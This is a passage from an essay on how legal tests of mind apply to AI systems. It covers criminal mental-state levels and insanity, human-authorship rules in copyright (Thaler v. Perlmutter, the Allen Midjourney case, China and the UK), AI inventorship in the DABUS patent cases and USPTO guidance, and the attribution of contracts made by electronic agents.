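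The 2018 experiments were closer to a real trial, because the stories no longer stated what John was thinking. Subjects had to work out from the circumstances whether he knew a relevant fact. With little or no training, they applied the levels largely as the *Model Penal Code* assumes, but they tended to think recklessness was enough for punishment where the law usually requires knowledge.

Real jurors hear days of evidence and argue with one another, so they may do better than people reading short stories alone. Still, a verdict that depends on whether the defendant acted knowingly or recklessly seems much less secure than one that depends on whether the defendant acted on purpose. The experiments also cannot show that jurors correctly infer what a real defendant was thinking, because John is fictional and the researchers decided his thoughts.

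### Insanity and understanding

Courts usually assume that a defendant understood what he was doing. The main exception is the insanity defence. In 1843 Daniel M'Naghten, who believed that the Tories were persecuting him, shot and killed the prime minister's private secretary, apparently mistaking him for the prime minister. The jury found him not guilty because he was insane. After a public outcry, the House of Lords asked the judges to state the law, and their answers became known as the M'Naghten rules.

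The rules presume that everyone is sane. To rebut the presumption, a defendant must prove that a disease of the mind caused him a defect of reason, and that as a result he did not know the nature and quality of his act or did not know that it was wrong. A man who cuts someone's throat believing he is slicing a loaf of bread does not know the nature of his act. In England "wrong" means against the law. In *R v Windle* (1952), a man who had given his wife a fatal dose of aspirin told the police that he supposed he would hang for it, and the remark helped to defeat his defence.

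The *Model Penal Code* has a broader test. *On Culpability and Crime* explains that the Code excuses a person who, because of mental disease or defect, lacked substantial capacity to appreciate that his conduct was criminal or to obey the law. This includes people who know the rules but cannot control themselves.

M'Naghten planned to kill a man and did so, which shows that someone can have intent without being blameworthy. Tort law also separates the two. *Student Doctrinal Outline at End of Battery* (AALS, 2021) gives the example of *McGuire v. Almy*, in which an insane woman hit her caregiver and her illness did not negate intent. So proof that an AI system pursued a harmful goal would not show that it understood why the goal was wrong. A language model could easily explain that killing is illegal, but the M'Naghten rules, like the test for mental capacity, are designed to find exceptions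 to the court's presumption that a person understands.

### What the tests take for granted

John's preparations on Monday are evidence of what he meant to do on Friday because he is the same man on both days. With an AI agent, one run of a model may write the plan and another may carry it out, perhaps with only a short note as guidance. If one copy has learned that cyclists use the trail and a second copy drops the planks, it is not obvious that anything knew enough to be reckless. Courts can combine what different people know under rules of attribution, but such a rule would not show that any one copy had a guilty mind.

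Jurors also rely on having a psychology similar to the defendant's. The Supreme Court was confident about Pentalpha because people who hide the origin of a design from their own lawyer usually have something to fear. Suppose an AI agent copies a fryer and asks a new instance of itself to search for patents, without saying where the design came from. It might be avoiding the truth, or it might have left that out to keep its instructions short. Its conduct would match Pentalpha's either way, and a juror's experience of people would be little help in telling which explanation was right.

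Finally, the tests depend on there being someone to blame. Just Security describes this as a premise of traditional criminal law, in which a responsible human agent is behind a wrongful act. Companies are a partial exception, and some computer scientists have proposed definitions of intent for algorithms that do not involve blame. But the four levels exist largely to match punishment to blame, so a court that could not punish a program would have much less reason to care whether it acted knowingly or recklessly.

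## The view that only a human can be an author

Copyright cases can also depend on what someone was thinking. Copyright normally belongs first to a work's author, so courts have had to decide what makes someone an author. The leading American case is about a photograph of Oscar Wilde that Napoleon Sarony took in 1882. The Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company sold copies without Sarony's permission and argued that a photograph has no author because a camera only records what is in front of it. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies and arranged the light, so the picture expressed his own "original intellectual conceptions". The Court did not decide whether an ordinary snapshot would qualify.

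In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a telephone company had listed its subscribers in alphabetical order, and a rival publisher copied many of the listings. The Supreme Court described the level of creativity required for copyright as "extremely low", but held that the alphabetical list did not reach it. The work of compiling the list made no difference, because copyright depends on originality, not effort.

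Courts in the European Union look for the author's free and creative choices. In *Painer* (2011), a case about portrait photographs, the EU's Court of Justice explained that a photographer can make such choices about the pose, the lighting, the angle and how to develop the print. Choices that technical rules dictate do not count.

If a court looked only at the finished picture, many AI images would meet all these standards. People who think that only a human can be an author reply that the standards were always about what a person put into the work.

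### The reasoning in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who has brought similar cases about patents, built an AI system called the Creativity Machine. He applied to register copyright in one of its images, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". On the form he named the machine as the author and himself as the owner, and described the image as "Created autonomously by machine". The U.S. Copyright Office refused because no human had created the image, and Thaler sued.

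The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, upheld the refusal. The Copyright Act of 1976 does not define "author", so Judge Millett (2025), in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, looked for clues in the provisions that mention authors or machines:

- Copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists, so an author must be able to own property.
- It usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and machines do not have lives in that sense.
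- Some of a dead author's rights pass to a widow or widower, children or grandchildren.
- An owner who transfers a copyright must sign a document, and a machine has no signature.
- Unpublished works have protection whatever the author's nationality or domicile, and a machine has neither.
- The authors of a joint work must intend to merge their contributions, but machines "lack minds and do not intend anything".
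- Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools, with owners who can have them repaired.

Each of these clues is weak alone. Many authors die childless, and Millett acknowledged that married women in the nineteenth century were authors even though the law barred them from owning copyrights. She held only that the provisions, taken together, make much better sense if authors are human. The history supports her reading. The Copyright Office had adopted a human-authorship rule by 1973, and in 1978 a commission that Congress had set up to study the subject called the computer an "inert instrument" that does only what someone directs it to do. This describes AI agents poorly, but Millett was using it as evidence of what Congress meant by "author" in 1976, so later changes in computers don't matter for that purpose.

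The remark that machines do not intend anything is the court's only finding about a machine's mind, and Millett cited no evidence for it. She hardly needed any, because on her reading an author has to be human, so an AI system with real intentions would fail as well. She mentions Data, the *Star Trek* android whose intelligence is comparable to a person's, and leaves such beings for Congress and the Copyright Office to deal with if they ever exist. No machine can pass such a test by imitation, but the test would also exclude a machine that had everything copyright law values in an author except humanity.

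In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), an animal-rights group sued on behalf of a macaque that had taken pictures of itself with a photographer's camera. The appeals court for the western states ruled that the Copyright Act does not allow animals to sue. That ruling is about who can go to court, and Millett relied on it only as a strong hint that authors must be human.

### What remains open

The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author. If it does, Congress could not change the rule by an ordinary statute. The court also did not decide whether Thaler himself was the author because he had built and used the machine. He had lost the right to argue this by not raising it with the Copyright Office. His lawyer objects in *Reply Brief in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Abbott, 2026) that Thaler had only ever denied making a "traditional" human contribution.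 This fairly describes Thaler's later letters to the Office, but it is hard to reconcile with what he wrote on the form.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*). Its refusal sets no precedent and does not mean that the justices agreed with the D.C. Circuit. Other appeals courts can still disagree with the D.C. Circuit, though none has yet accepted a non-human author. The law firm Faegre Drinker, in *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), concludes that the point now "appears settled". This is probably right in practice, because a single office handles registration for the whole country and will keep applying its rule.

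The Court's refusal to hear the case does not settle whether people can be authors of what they make with AI. In *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, the government's lawyers, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026), had urged the Court not to take the case, partly because it was narrow. Thaler had disclaimed any creative role in the image, so the only issue was whether a machine could be the author.

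### Companies as authors

Thaler's best argument is that some authors already aren't human. When an employee creates something as part of her job, the Copyright Act treats it as a "work made for hire" and the employer "is considered the author", so a film studio can be the author of a film. Thaler's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) points out that corporations have been authors in this way for over a century without controversy. He also argued that the Creativity Machine was in effect his employee, which would make him the author of its picture.

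Millett's answer depends on the word "considered". A human employee creates the work, and the law instantly transfers authorship to the employer. She wrote that Congress was careful not to use the word "author" by itself for anything that isn't human.

Abbott found an apparent counterexample in the Act's definition of a "United States work", which covers works whose authors are all "legal entities" with headquarters in the country and does not use the word "considered". He also cites the definition of an anonymous work as one in which no natural person is identified as the author. This example is much weaker, because the definition also covers a novel whose writer keeps her name off the cover.

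The first example seems to show that Millett overstated her point about the wording, but it doesn't save Thaler's case. Those legal entities are authors because of the rule on works made for hire, and in every ordinary case under that rule a person has made something for the company to own, as animators do for a studio. In Thaler's case, a machine made the picture and a man wants to own it, so the rule gives his claim little support. Sauer and colleagues add that a machine cannot take a job or sign an agreement to make a work for hire. Patently-O's *Human Authorship Requirement for AI-Generated Works* (2025) nevertheless calls Thaler's argument "at least credible", and it is credible as a reading of one section of the statute.

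Thaler called the machine the author in order to get a copyright for himself, not for the machine. He argued that people will use creative AI less if they cannot own the results. Millett replied that machines do not respond to economic incentives, and that people who use AI can still get copyright in what they create with its help. It therefore matters how much of the creating they have to do themselves.

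### How much control is enough

The Copyright Office now focuses less on who or what made a work than on "the extent to which the human had creative control over the work's expression", a working test quoted by Sauer and colleagues. Applicants must disclose any substantial AI-generated material and exclude it from their claim.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025) applies the test to common ways of using AI. A person who uses AI as an aid keeps her copyright, and she can own the copyright in her contributions to a work that also contains AI-generated material. She has no copyright in material that the AI produced without enough human control. The Office concluded that a user's prompts alone do not provide enough control, because they essentially work as instructions conveying "unprotectable ideas" (quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown, 2026).

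This relies on an old distinction between ideas, which anyone may use, and the way somebody expresses them. If a customer asks a painter for a fox asleep in a railway carriage, the painter is the author, because he decides how the fox is curled up and where the light falls. In the Office's view, someone who types the same request into an image generator is in the customer's position. The Office limited its conclusion to the technology then generally available, so it might reach a different conclusion about a generator that reliably put everything where the user wanted it.

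Jason Allen is now testing this view in court. His picture "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. Allen made it with the image generator Midjourney, using at least 624 prompts and revisions to specify details such as the genre, tone and colours. He then altered the result in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. The US Copyright Office offered to register his own changes if he excluded the Midjourney image from his claim. He refused, and sued in Colorado when the Office rejected his claim to the whole picture.

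The number of prompts is not a strong argument by itself, because *Feist* rules out copyright as a reward for effort. Allen's comparison with photography is stronger. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*, he accuses the Office of a double standard, because photographers get copyright even when chance or the camera produces something they did not expect. Thaler's petition cites cases that support Allen's argument. One court protected a photograph whose photographer had simply been in the right place at the right time. Another wrote in 1951 that if a clap of thunder makes a copyist's hand slip, he may adopt the accidental variation as his own.

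The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that Allen supplied ideas and then picked his favourite from the results, and that he cannot adopt expression he did not author. A copyist whose hand slips at least makes the mark himself, whereas Midjourney produced the details of Allen's picture. Photographs are harder for the Office to distinguish from Allen's picture. A passer-by who photographs an arrest controls almost nothing in front of the lens, and Allen probably made more decisions about his picture than she did about hers. The best answer may be that her choices of where to stand and when to press the button fix exactly what appears in the photograph, while each of Allen's prompts left many different pictures possible. But 624 rounds of looking and revising must have narrowed the possibilities considerably, and the Office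 hasn't explained very convincingly why that cannot amount to control.

Faegre Drinker reported on 28 May 2026 that the case was still pending. By then, both sides had asked the judge to decide it without a trial. Frankfurt Kurnit expects the ruling to be the first by any court to directly address how much human direction is enough. The ruling may have only a modest practical effect on people willing to exclude the generated parts of their work, since the Office says it has already registered thousands of works made using AI.

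### China and the United Kingdom

In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court reached nearly the opposite conclusion about prompts. Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman and posted it online. Liu removed the watermark and used the picture to illustrate a poem. The court held that Li was the author and ordered Liu to apologise and pay him 500 yuan (about $70). Li had chosen and arranged the prompts, set the parameters, and adjusted his instructions in response to early results until he was satisfied. The judges found that these choices reflected his own aesthetic judgement. The Copyright Office had similar evidence about Allen but concluded that he had supplied only ideas.

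Abbott cites China as a country that already protects AI-generated works, but *Li v. Liu* would not have helped Thaler much. The Beijing court also held that an AI model cannot be an author. It protected the picture because of what Li had contributed, and Thaler had told the Copyright Office that he made no traditional contribution.

British law comes much closer to what Thaler wanted. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects computer-generated works that have no human author. Section 9(3) treats the person who made the necessary arrangements for creating such a work as its author. For generative AI, according to RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*, this will usually be the person who enters the prompts. That is uncertain, because in a 2006 case about a pool video game, the High Court held that the game's designer, not the player, had made the arrangements for the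 images on the screen.

A work covered by section 9(3) must still be original, and English courts now define originality much as the EU's court does, by the author's free and creative choices. It is hard to see how a work with no human author could contain any. Mondaq's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* notes that respondents to a government consultation found the provision uncertain and that few rely on it.

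The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (18 March 2026) proposes to remove this protection unless evidence of its value emerges, and to keep copyright for works that people make with AI assistance. The government reasons that copyright exists to encourage and reward human creativity. The proposal has no legal effect until Parliament amends the Act.

### One picture made three ways

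Suppose an illustrator wants a picture of a fox asleep in a railway carriage. She could type one sentence into an image generator and keep the first result. She could spend a month on 600 prompts, changing details such as the upholstery and the weather. Or she could write a few dozen prompts and then repaint the fox's face and the view from the window herself. Suppose all three methods happen to produce the same picture. Her rights in each case would probably be as follows.

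| Method | United States | China, following *Li v. Liu* | United Kingdom, under the 1988 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | No copyright | Probably no copyright, because she made so few choices | Copyright under section 9(3), if the work counts as original |
| 600 prompts | No copyright in the Copyright Office's view, though *Allen* could change this | Copyright in the whole picture | Copyright, either as her own work or under section 9(3) |
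| Prompts and editing | Copyright in her changes only | Copyright in her changes, and probably in the whole picture | Copyright in her changes as her own work, and perhaps in the rest under section 9(3) |

Abbott thinks it is odd and wrong that three identical pictures could have different legal protection. He relies on *Star Athletica v. Varsity Brands*, a 2017 case about cheerleading uniforms in which the Supreme Court refused to consider a designer's methods and looked only at how people perceive the design. Sauer and colleagues reply that the Court was deciding whether decoration can be separated from a useful object, which has nothing to do with who counts as an author. They seem to have the better argument, because if two poets independently wrote the same line, each would be the author of her own, and a court could learn that only by finding out how each came to write it.

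However, it is harder to prove how the picture was made than to show the picture itself. The Copyright Office knows about the 600 prompts only if the illustrator mentions them, and her claim is more likely to succeed in the United States if she says she painted the fox by hand. In China she has a reason to save every prompt, because her claim depends on showing the choices she made.

In Britain, whether she wrote 600 prompts or one currently affects mainly how long her copyright lasts. It lasts for her lifetime plus 70 years if she is an author in the ordinary sense, but only 50 years from the end of the year in which she made the work if it is computer-generated. If Parliament repeals section 9(3), that difference could decide whether she has any copyright, and British judges would have to answer the question that Allen has asked the court in Colorado.

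## The view that only a human can be an inventor

Under American law, a film studio can be the author of a film, but it cannot be an inventor, and neither can any other company. A company that wants a patent has to get the rights from the person who had the idea. The patent lets the company stop others from using the invention, usually for up to 20 years, in return for publishing how it works.

American courts identify the inventor by asking who conceived the invention. Conception is probably the most explicitly mental test in intellectual property law. A leading case is *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994), decided by the Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals.

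### Who conceived of treating HIV with AZT

In October 1984, a scientist at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome chose AZT, a known compound, for tests against two mouse viruses. The results were good, and by 6 February 1985 the company had drafted a patent application for using AZT to treat people with HIV. It had not yet tested AZT against HIV. It sent a sample, labelled "Compound S", to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, where scientists found that it was active against the virus.

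Barr Laboratories later wanted to sell a generic version of AZT. It argued that two NIH scientists were joint inventors, because Burroughs Wellcome had only hoped that the drug would work until the scientists' results came in. Barr said it had a licence from the government, which would own the scientists' share of the patents, so winning the argument about joint inventorship could have let it sell the drug.

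The court rejected the argument for five of the company's six patents. It defined conception as the formation in the inventor's mind of "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be a particular solution, not just a research plan, and clear enough for a skilled person to carry out without extensive experiments. But the inventor doesn't have to know the invention will work, and his reasons for choosing it are irrelevant.

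The inventor also needs corroboration, preferably a document from the time. Burroughs Wellcome's draft was good evidence because it identified the compound and explained how to prepare it and what dose to give. The court added that conception "occurs in the inventors' minds, not on paper", so the draft was only evidence of it.

The court applied this strictly to the sixth patent, which covered using AZT to raise a patient's count of T-cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. No document stated that the company's scientists had thought of this use before an NIH study of patients showed the rise. Experts might have predicted it, but the court sent back to the lower court the question of whether these inventors had actually had the idea. Judge Lourie dissented. He thought this was like counting the use of aspirin to relieve pain and the triggering of aspirin's pain-relieving mechanism as two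 separate inventions.

The test is subjective but in some ways undemanding. An inventor doesn't need a correct theory of why a drug should work, or any theory at all, so a machine would not fail merely because it had no beliefs about its invention. A machine can also produce the usual evidence of conception. A skilled chemist could have followed the AZT draft just as easily if a language model had written it. The draft would then fail to prove conception only if the idea had never formed in a mind, or had formed in one that the law doesn't count.

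### Joint inventors

When several people contribute to an invention, courts need to know which of them are inventors. Jaswant Pannu, a doctor, designed a plastic lens for the eye with smooth loops that would not snag the tissue. William Link, who ran a lens manufacturer, suggested making it from a single piece of plastic. Pannu patented the one-piece lens in his own name and sued a competitor, Iolab, which replied that the patent was invalid because it did not name Link as an inventor.

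In the Federal Circuit's *Pannu v. Iolab Corp* (1998), the judges held that a jury could find that Link was a joint inventor. Under what lawyers now call the *Pannu* factors, each joint inventor must:

- contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or to putting it into practice
- make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention
- do more than explain well-known concepts or the current state of the art to the real inventors

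A small suggestion does not make someone a joint inventor. Manatt's *No Joint Inventorship When Contribution Is Insignificant* describes a dispute over a two-step method of precooking meat. An equipment manufacturer claimed joint inventorship based on the idea of preheating the meat in an infrared oven. It lost because the patent's description mentioned this idea only once, as an alternative to a microwave.

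### The DABUS applications

Stephen Thaler, who lost the copyright case about the Creativity Machine, says that another of his AI systems, DABUS, invented a food container and an emergency light beacon. From 2018 he applied for patents around the world as test cases. He named DABUS as the inventor and claimed the patents for himself because he owned DABUS.

The American applications failed because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual". In the Federal Circuit's *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), Judge Stark held that this means a human being. The Act refers to an inventor as "himself or herself" and never as "itself". It also requires inventors to swear that they believe they are the original inventors. Stark did not decide whether an AI system can form beliefs, but noted that Thaler had submitted the statement on DABUS's behalf.

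In the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), Lord Kitchin held that the Patents Act 1977, read as a whole, allows only a natural person to be an inventor. The Act's definition of the inventor as "the actual deviser of the invention" looks more promising for a machine, because it describes what the inventor did and not what kind of being the inventor is. Lord Kitchin wrote that DABUS had "created or generated" the products, to avoid prejudging whether it had devised them. The Canadian Patent Office's *Thaler, Stephen L. (Re)* (2025) states that DABUS did devise them, but the Office still refused the application.

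None of these decisions rests on a finding about what DABUS did. The American patent office never challenged Thaler's account, and Lord Kitchin pointed out that nobody had investigated whether DABUS created the inventions. According to IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023), Australia's High Court was less willing to accept Thaler's account. DABUS may have come up with the container unaided, or Thaler may have steered it to the design. The cases are therefore strong authority on the meaning of "inventor", but they are not evidence about whether a machine can conceive anything. Lord Kitchin said the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and called DABUS a sophisticated tool.

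Thaler argued to the Canadian board that the meanings of words change, as "computer" once meant a person who did calculations and now means a machine. The board found no evidence that "inventor" had changed in the same way. The board was surely right about ordinary usage in 2025, but its finding may become less convincing as people get used to crediting machines with discoveries. Thaler has appealed to the Federal Court of Canada, and a decision was expected in 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Inventor Coming to Canada*.

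Thaler has also argued that whoever owns the machine owns its inventions, much as a farmer owns his cow's calf. Lenczner Slaght (2025), a Canadian law firm, explains that the UK Supreme Court rejected the comparison because a calf is tangible property and an idea isn't. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court rejected a similar argument in 2025. According to AIPPI's *AI as an Inventor of Patents*, the court reasoned that DABUS was not a tangible thing that Thaler could possess. It also limited inventors to natural persons and left any reform to lawmakers.

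The European Patent Office refused Thaler too. South Africa granted him a patent with DABUS as the inventor, but Mondaq's *Canadian Patent Appeal Board Says AI Cannot Be an Inventor* attributes this to the country's lack of substantive examination, so the grant is a poor precedent. In Australia, a judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but an appeal court overturned his decision in 2022, and the High Court then declined to hear the case.

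### The German compromise

The German Federal Court of Justice's *DABUS* (2024) also limits inventors to natural persons, but the court let Thaler name himself as the inventor and add that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention. An applicant can and must name a person even if an AI system found the invention, as D Young & Co's *German Federal Court of Justice* explains. The person qualifies through a contribution that "significantly influenced the overall success", in the translation given by heise's *BGH on Dabus*. Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court reached a similar result in June 2025, when it refused to register DABUS as the inventor but let the application go ahead with Thaler named instead.

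Malte Köllner, interviewed in JUVE Patent's *You can file patent applications on AI-assisted inventions*, takes the German decision to mean that the human contribution need not be creative. He thinks a person who gives an AI system a suitable problem can be the inventor if the system responds with an invention. *Burroughs Wellcome* required more, since a general goal was not enough for conception. Suppose a chemist asks an AI for a coating that keeps ice off propellers, and it replies with a complete recipe. She supplied only the goal, and the AI supplied all the particulars. She could probably name herself as the inventor in Germany, but her position in the United States is much less clear.

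### What a person must show in the United States

The Federal Circuit expressly left open whether people can patent inventions they make with AI assistance. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has tried twice to explain how its examiners should treat such inventions.

In its guidance of February 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office applied the *Pannu* factors even when only one person was involved. In effect, it treated the AI system as a collaborator that could not be an inventor, and asked whether the person's own contribution was significant. Someone who merely recognised that the AI's output was an invention would not necessarily qualify as an inventor.

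The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew all of this in November 2025. The *Pannu* factors now apply only between human beings, and a person who works alone with AI must meet the ordinary test of conception. The Office compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases, and says they may "generate ideas" but remain tools. Rich and Borella (2025) point out that both versions rest on the same court decisions. They attribute the revision to the change of administration rather than any change in the law, and say the new leadership wanted examiners to be more willing to grant patents.

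The 2025 test may not be easier to pass than the 2024 one. Suppose a chatbot, not Link, had told Pannu to make his lens from one piece of plastic. Under the 2024 guidance, Pannu would probably have qualified as an inventor, because the smooth loops were his own idea and a significant part of the lens. Under the 2025 guidance, he would have needed to conceive the complete lens, and there would have been no second inventor to supply the part he didn't conceive.

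Whether Pannu conceived the complete lens depends on whether a person can conceive an invention by learning about it. The USPTO asks whether the person "possessed knowledge of all the limitations of the claimed invention", meaning all its features. Pannu would have known them all after reading the chatbot's answer. The USPTO also cites Samuel Morse, who remained the inventor of his telegraph although he got information from books and experts. But Link's suggestion was more than background information, which is why he might have been a joint inventor. If a human colleague had given Pannu the whole design, nobody would say that Pannu had conceived it by reading it. A court that applied the same standard to the chatbot could find that no one had conceived the complete lens, and hold the patent invalid.

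Until a court decides this, the chemist with the propeller coating would be wise to do more than read the recipe. She must at least be able to describe every feature of the coating precisely enough for a skilled person to make it, and she needs dated records to prove it. Mondaq's *USPTO Publishes New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* advises applicants to make sure at least one human conceived each claimed feature. Her case would be stronger if the coating had cracked in the cold and she had worked out herself which ingredient to replace, though that would not make the rest of the recipe hers.

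An examiner may never ask about this, because the USPTO generally presumes that the named inventors are the true ones. A competitor accused of infringement has much more reason to ask. Iolab challenged Pannu's patent by pointing to what Link had told him, and a defendant in Iolab's position today would want to see the inventor's AI chat history. The defendant would still need clear and convincing evidence, which is a heavy burden.

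### An idea that nobody had

The German court relied on a factual finding that no existing system looks for technical solutions "without any human preparation or influence" (quoted in Foley & Lardner's *German High Court Rules AI-Generated Inventions Can Receive Patent Protection*). That was reasonable in 2024, but AI systems have since made discoveries with very little human help.

*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) presents a new method for a famous problem in logic. The problem is to decide whether a list of conditions, each offering up to three alternatives, can all be true together. Many computer scientists had believed that solving it must take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted this the same month with a machine-checked proof, which Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), and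 Anthropic's algorithm refutes it too. One of Anthropic's internal Claude models found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

Mathematics as such is not patentable, so there was no inventor to name. But if the model had found a better battery fluid in the same way, and had written down its ingredients and how to make it, the solution would have been complete before any person had thought of it. The description would have been as specific as the AZT draft, and a skilled chemist could have followed it.

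No human clearly conceived the battery fluid. The engineers who trained the model may never have thought about batteries, and the manager who asked for a better one had no specific fluid in mind. The first employee to read the model's answer would have a definite idea of the fluid, but so would the second. If reading the answer is enough for conception, anyone who understands it meets the test. If it isn't, the fluid has no inventor, and nobody can get a valid American patent on it.

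The German premise is still literally true, since people built the model and ran it. But hundreds of engineers might then claim to have significantly influenced the result. Köllner avoids this problem by interpreting the inventor as the person who gave the AI its task, but that interpretation fails once an AI agent chooses its own tasks.

### Whether anyone needs the incentive

Ryan Abbott, who also represented Thaler in the patent cases, argued to the Federal Circuit that patents on AI-generated inventions would encourage innovation and public disclosure. A company that cannot patent what its AI finds has less reason to pay for the search and more reason to keep the results secret. The court called such arguments speculative and said they had no basis in the statute. The Canadian board replied that AI systems do not need incentives, as described in Mondaq's *Robots Rejected*.

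The Canadian reply is true but doesn't answer Abbott's argument, because he wants the reward to go to the machine's owner, who does respond to money. Employers already own most of what their staff invent, and people accept this even though the employers did not have the ideas.

A better objection is that ideas may become so easy to produce that nobody needs a 20-year monopoly as a reward for having them. Whether that is true depends on the industry. Burroughs Wellcome drafted a patent application about three months after choosing AZT for testing, but it could not sell the drug until 1987, after clinical trials. If an AI had suggested AZT overnight, the trials would still have been necessary, and a company might not have paid for them without a patent. The case for a patent is much weaker for a coating that anyone can mix and test in an afternoon. The owner of a good AI system could claim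 thousands of such coatings and charge everyone else for ideas they would soon have had anyway.

Abbott makes a fairly good argument for allowing patents on some inventions made by AI systems, especially drugs. His argument is weaker as a case for naming the AI as the inventor, because the German approach gives the owner a patent without doing so. The American rule might usefully keep ideas that machines produce easily free for everyone to use, but only if applicants are honest about where their ideas came from. Thaler said that a machine had made his invention, and the USPTO rejected his application. If he had named himself as the inventor and not mentioned DABUS, the Office would probably have presumed that he was.

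## The view that a machine's acts belong to whoever uses it: electronic contracting

A contract can be valid even if no human ever thought about it, because contract law relies on the outward signs of agreement that Holmes described, and software can produce those. By contrast, there may be no valid American patent on an invention that no human conceived.

### Agreement as outward conduct

In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), decided by the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia, there were strong outward signs that A. H. Zehmer meant to sell his farm, though he said the sale was a joke. He and the buyer, W. O. Lucy, had discussed the deal for some 40 minutes, Zehmer had rewritten the agreement so that his wife could sign too, and it provided for a check on the title. But Zehmer had drunk a good deal of whiskey when he wrote the agreement on the back of a restaurant bill, and his wife signed after he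 whispered to her that it was a joke. If Lucy had known about the joke, the agreement would not have bound Zehmer.

Machines fit into this scheme quite easily. In an English case of 1971, Lord Denning said that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting money in. In 2007 the English High Court held that insurers had to honour policies that their software issued automatically, even if nobody at the insurer yet knew about them. In both cases, a business had chosen in advance to be bound by whatever contracts its machine made. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the leading decision on contracts between two programs, discusses both.

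A program can therefore pass the test for agreement without having a mind. This result is not strange, because the contract binds the program's user. It is difficult to decide who the user is, and what happens when the program does something that person would never have done.

### What the statutes provide

Every American state except New York has adopted a version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute. Section 2(6) defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to one, "without review or action by an individual".

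Section 14 lets these programs make contracts. As worded in the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, it allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A person can also make a contract with a program, for instance by clicking a button they know will complete a purchase. UETA's drafters commented that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Section 14 leaves the contract's terms to ordinary law.

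Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person "if it was the act of the person", which a party can prove in any manner. The drafters wrote in a comment that a person's acts include those of his electronic agent, which they called a tool. They also foresaw programs that learn from experience, and suggested that courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent to account for them.

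Section 10 lets an individual cancel a transaction if he made a mistake while dealing with someone else's program and the program gave him no chance to prevent or correct it. He must report the error promptly, return what he received and not have benefited from it. Someone who orders 100 kettles instead of 10 from a website with no confirmation page could use this rule, but not someone whose own software placed the mistaken order.

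Congress passed a similar law, E-SIGN, in 2000. Its definition of an electronic agent, in the U.S. Code's *Commerce and Trade* (2000), is nearly the same as UETA's. The main rule is in section 7001(h) of the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, although some guides cite subsection (e), which covers record-keeping. Under subsection (h), nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because electronic agents helped to form it, so long as their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN doesn't explain when an action is attributable, so a court has to look elsewhere, usually to state law.

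Virginia and Maryland also have the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), which covers deals in software and digital information. The Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* (2000) allows programs to make contracts with each other, but lets a court grant relief if their actions resulted from "fraud, electronic mistake, or the like". This is more generous to users than section 10 of UETA, because it does not require a human error. Virginia also ignores any term that a human customer adds if the customer had reason to know that the program could not react to it. Typing "I reject clause 9" into the delivery notes of an ordinary website therefore has no effect. It might have one if the seller used an AI agent that could read the note and reply.

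### The international rules and the word "autonomous"

For contracts between parties in different countries, Article 12 of the United Nations Electronic Communications Convention (2005) stops courts from refusing to enforce a contract "on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed or intervened" in each of the automated steps. In 2024, the UN's trade law commission adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) for countries to copy into their own legislation. Its Article 5 extends the same protection to individual actions taken while a contract is in force, such as an insurer's system rejecting a claim.

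Article 7 supplies the attribution rule that E-SIGN lacks. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". A court might consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. It doesn't have to find out what the user was thinking or whether he knew what the system was doing, and an unexpected outcome doesn't by itself prevent attribution.

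UNCITRAL avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" in the Model Law because they might imply that a system has an independent will. Its guide to the Model Law describes automated systems as tools without a will of their own. The guide gives no evidence for this, just as Judge Millett gave none for his remark that machines do not intend anything. But Article 7 doesn't depend on this claim, since employees have wills and what they sign can still bind their employers.

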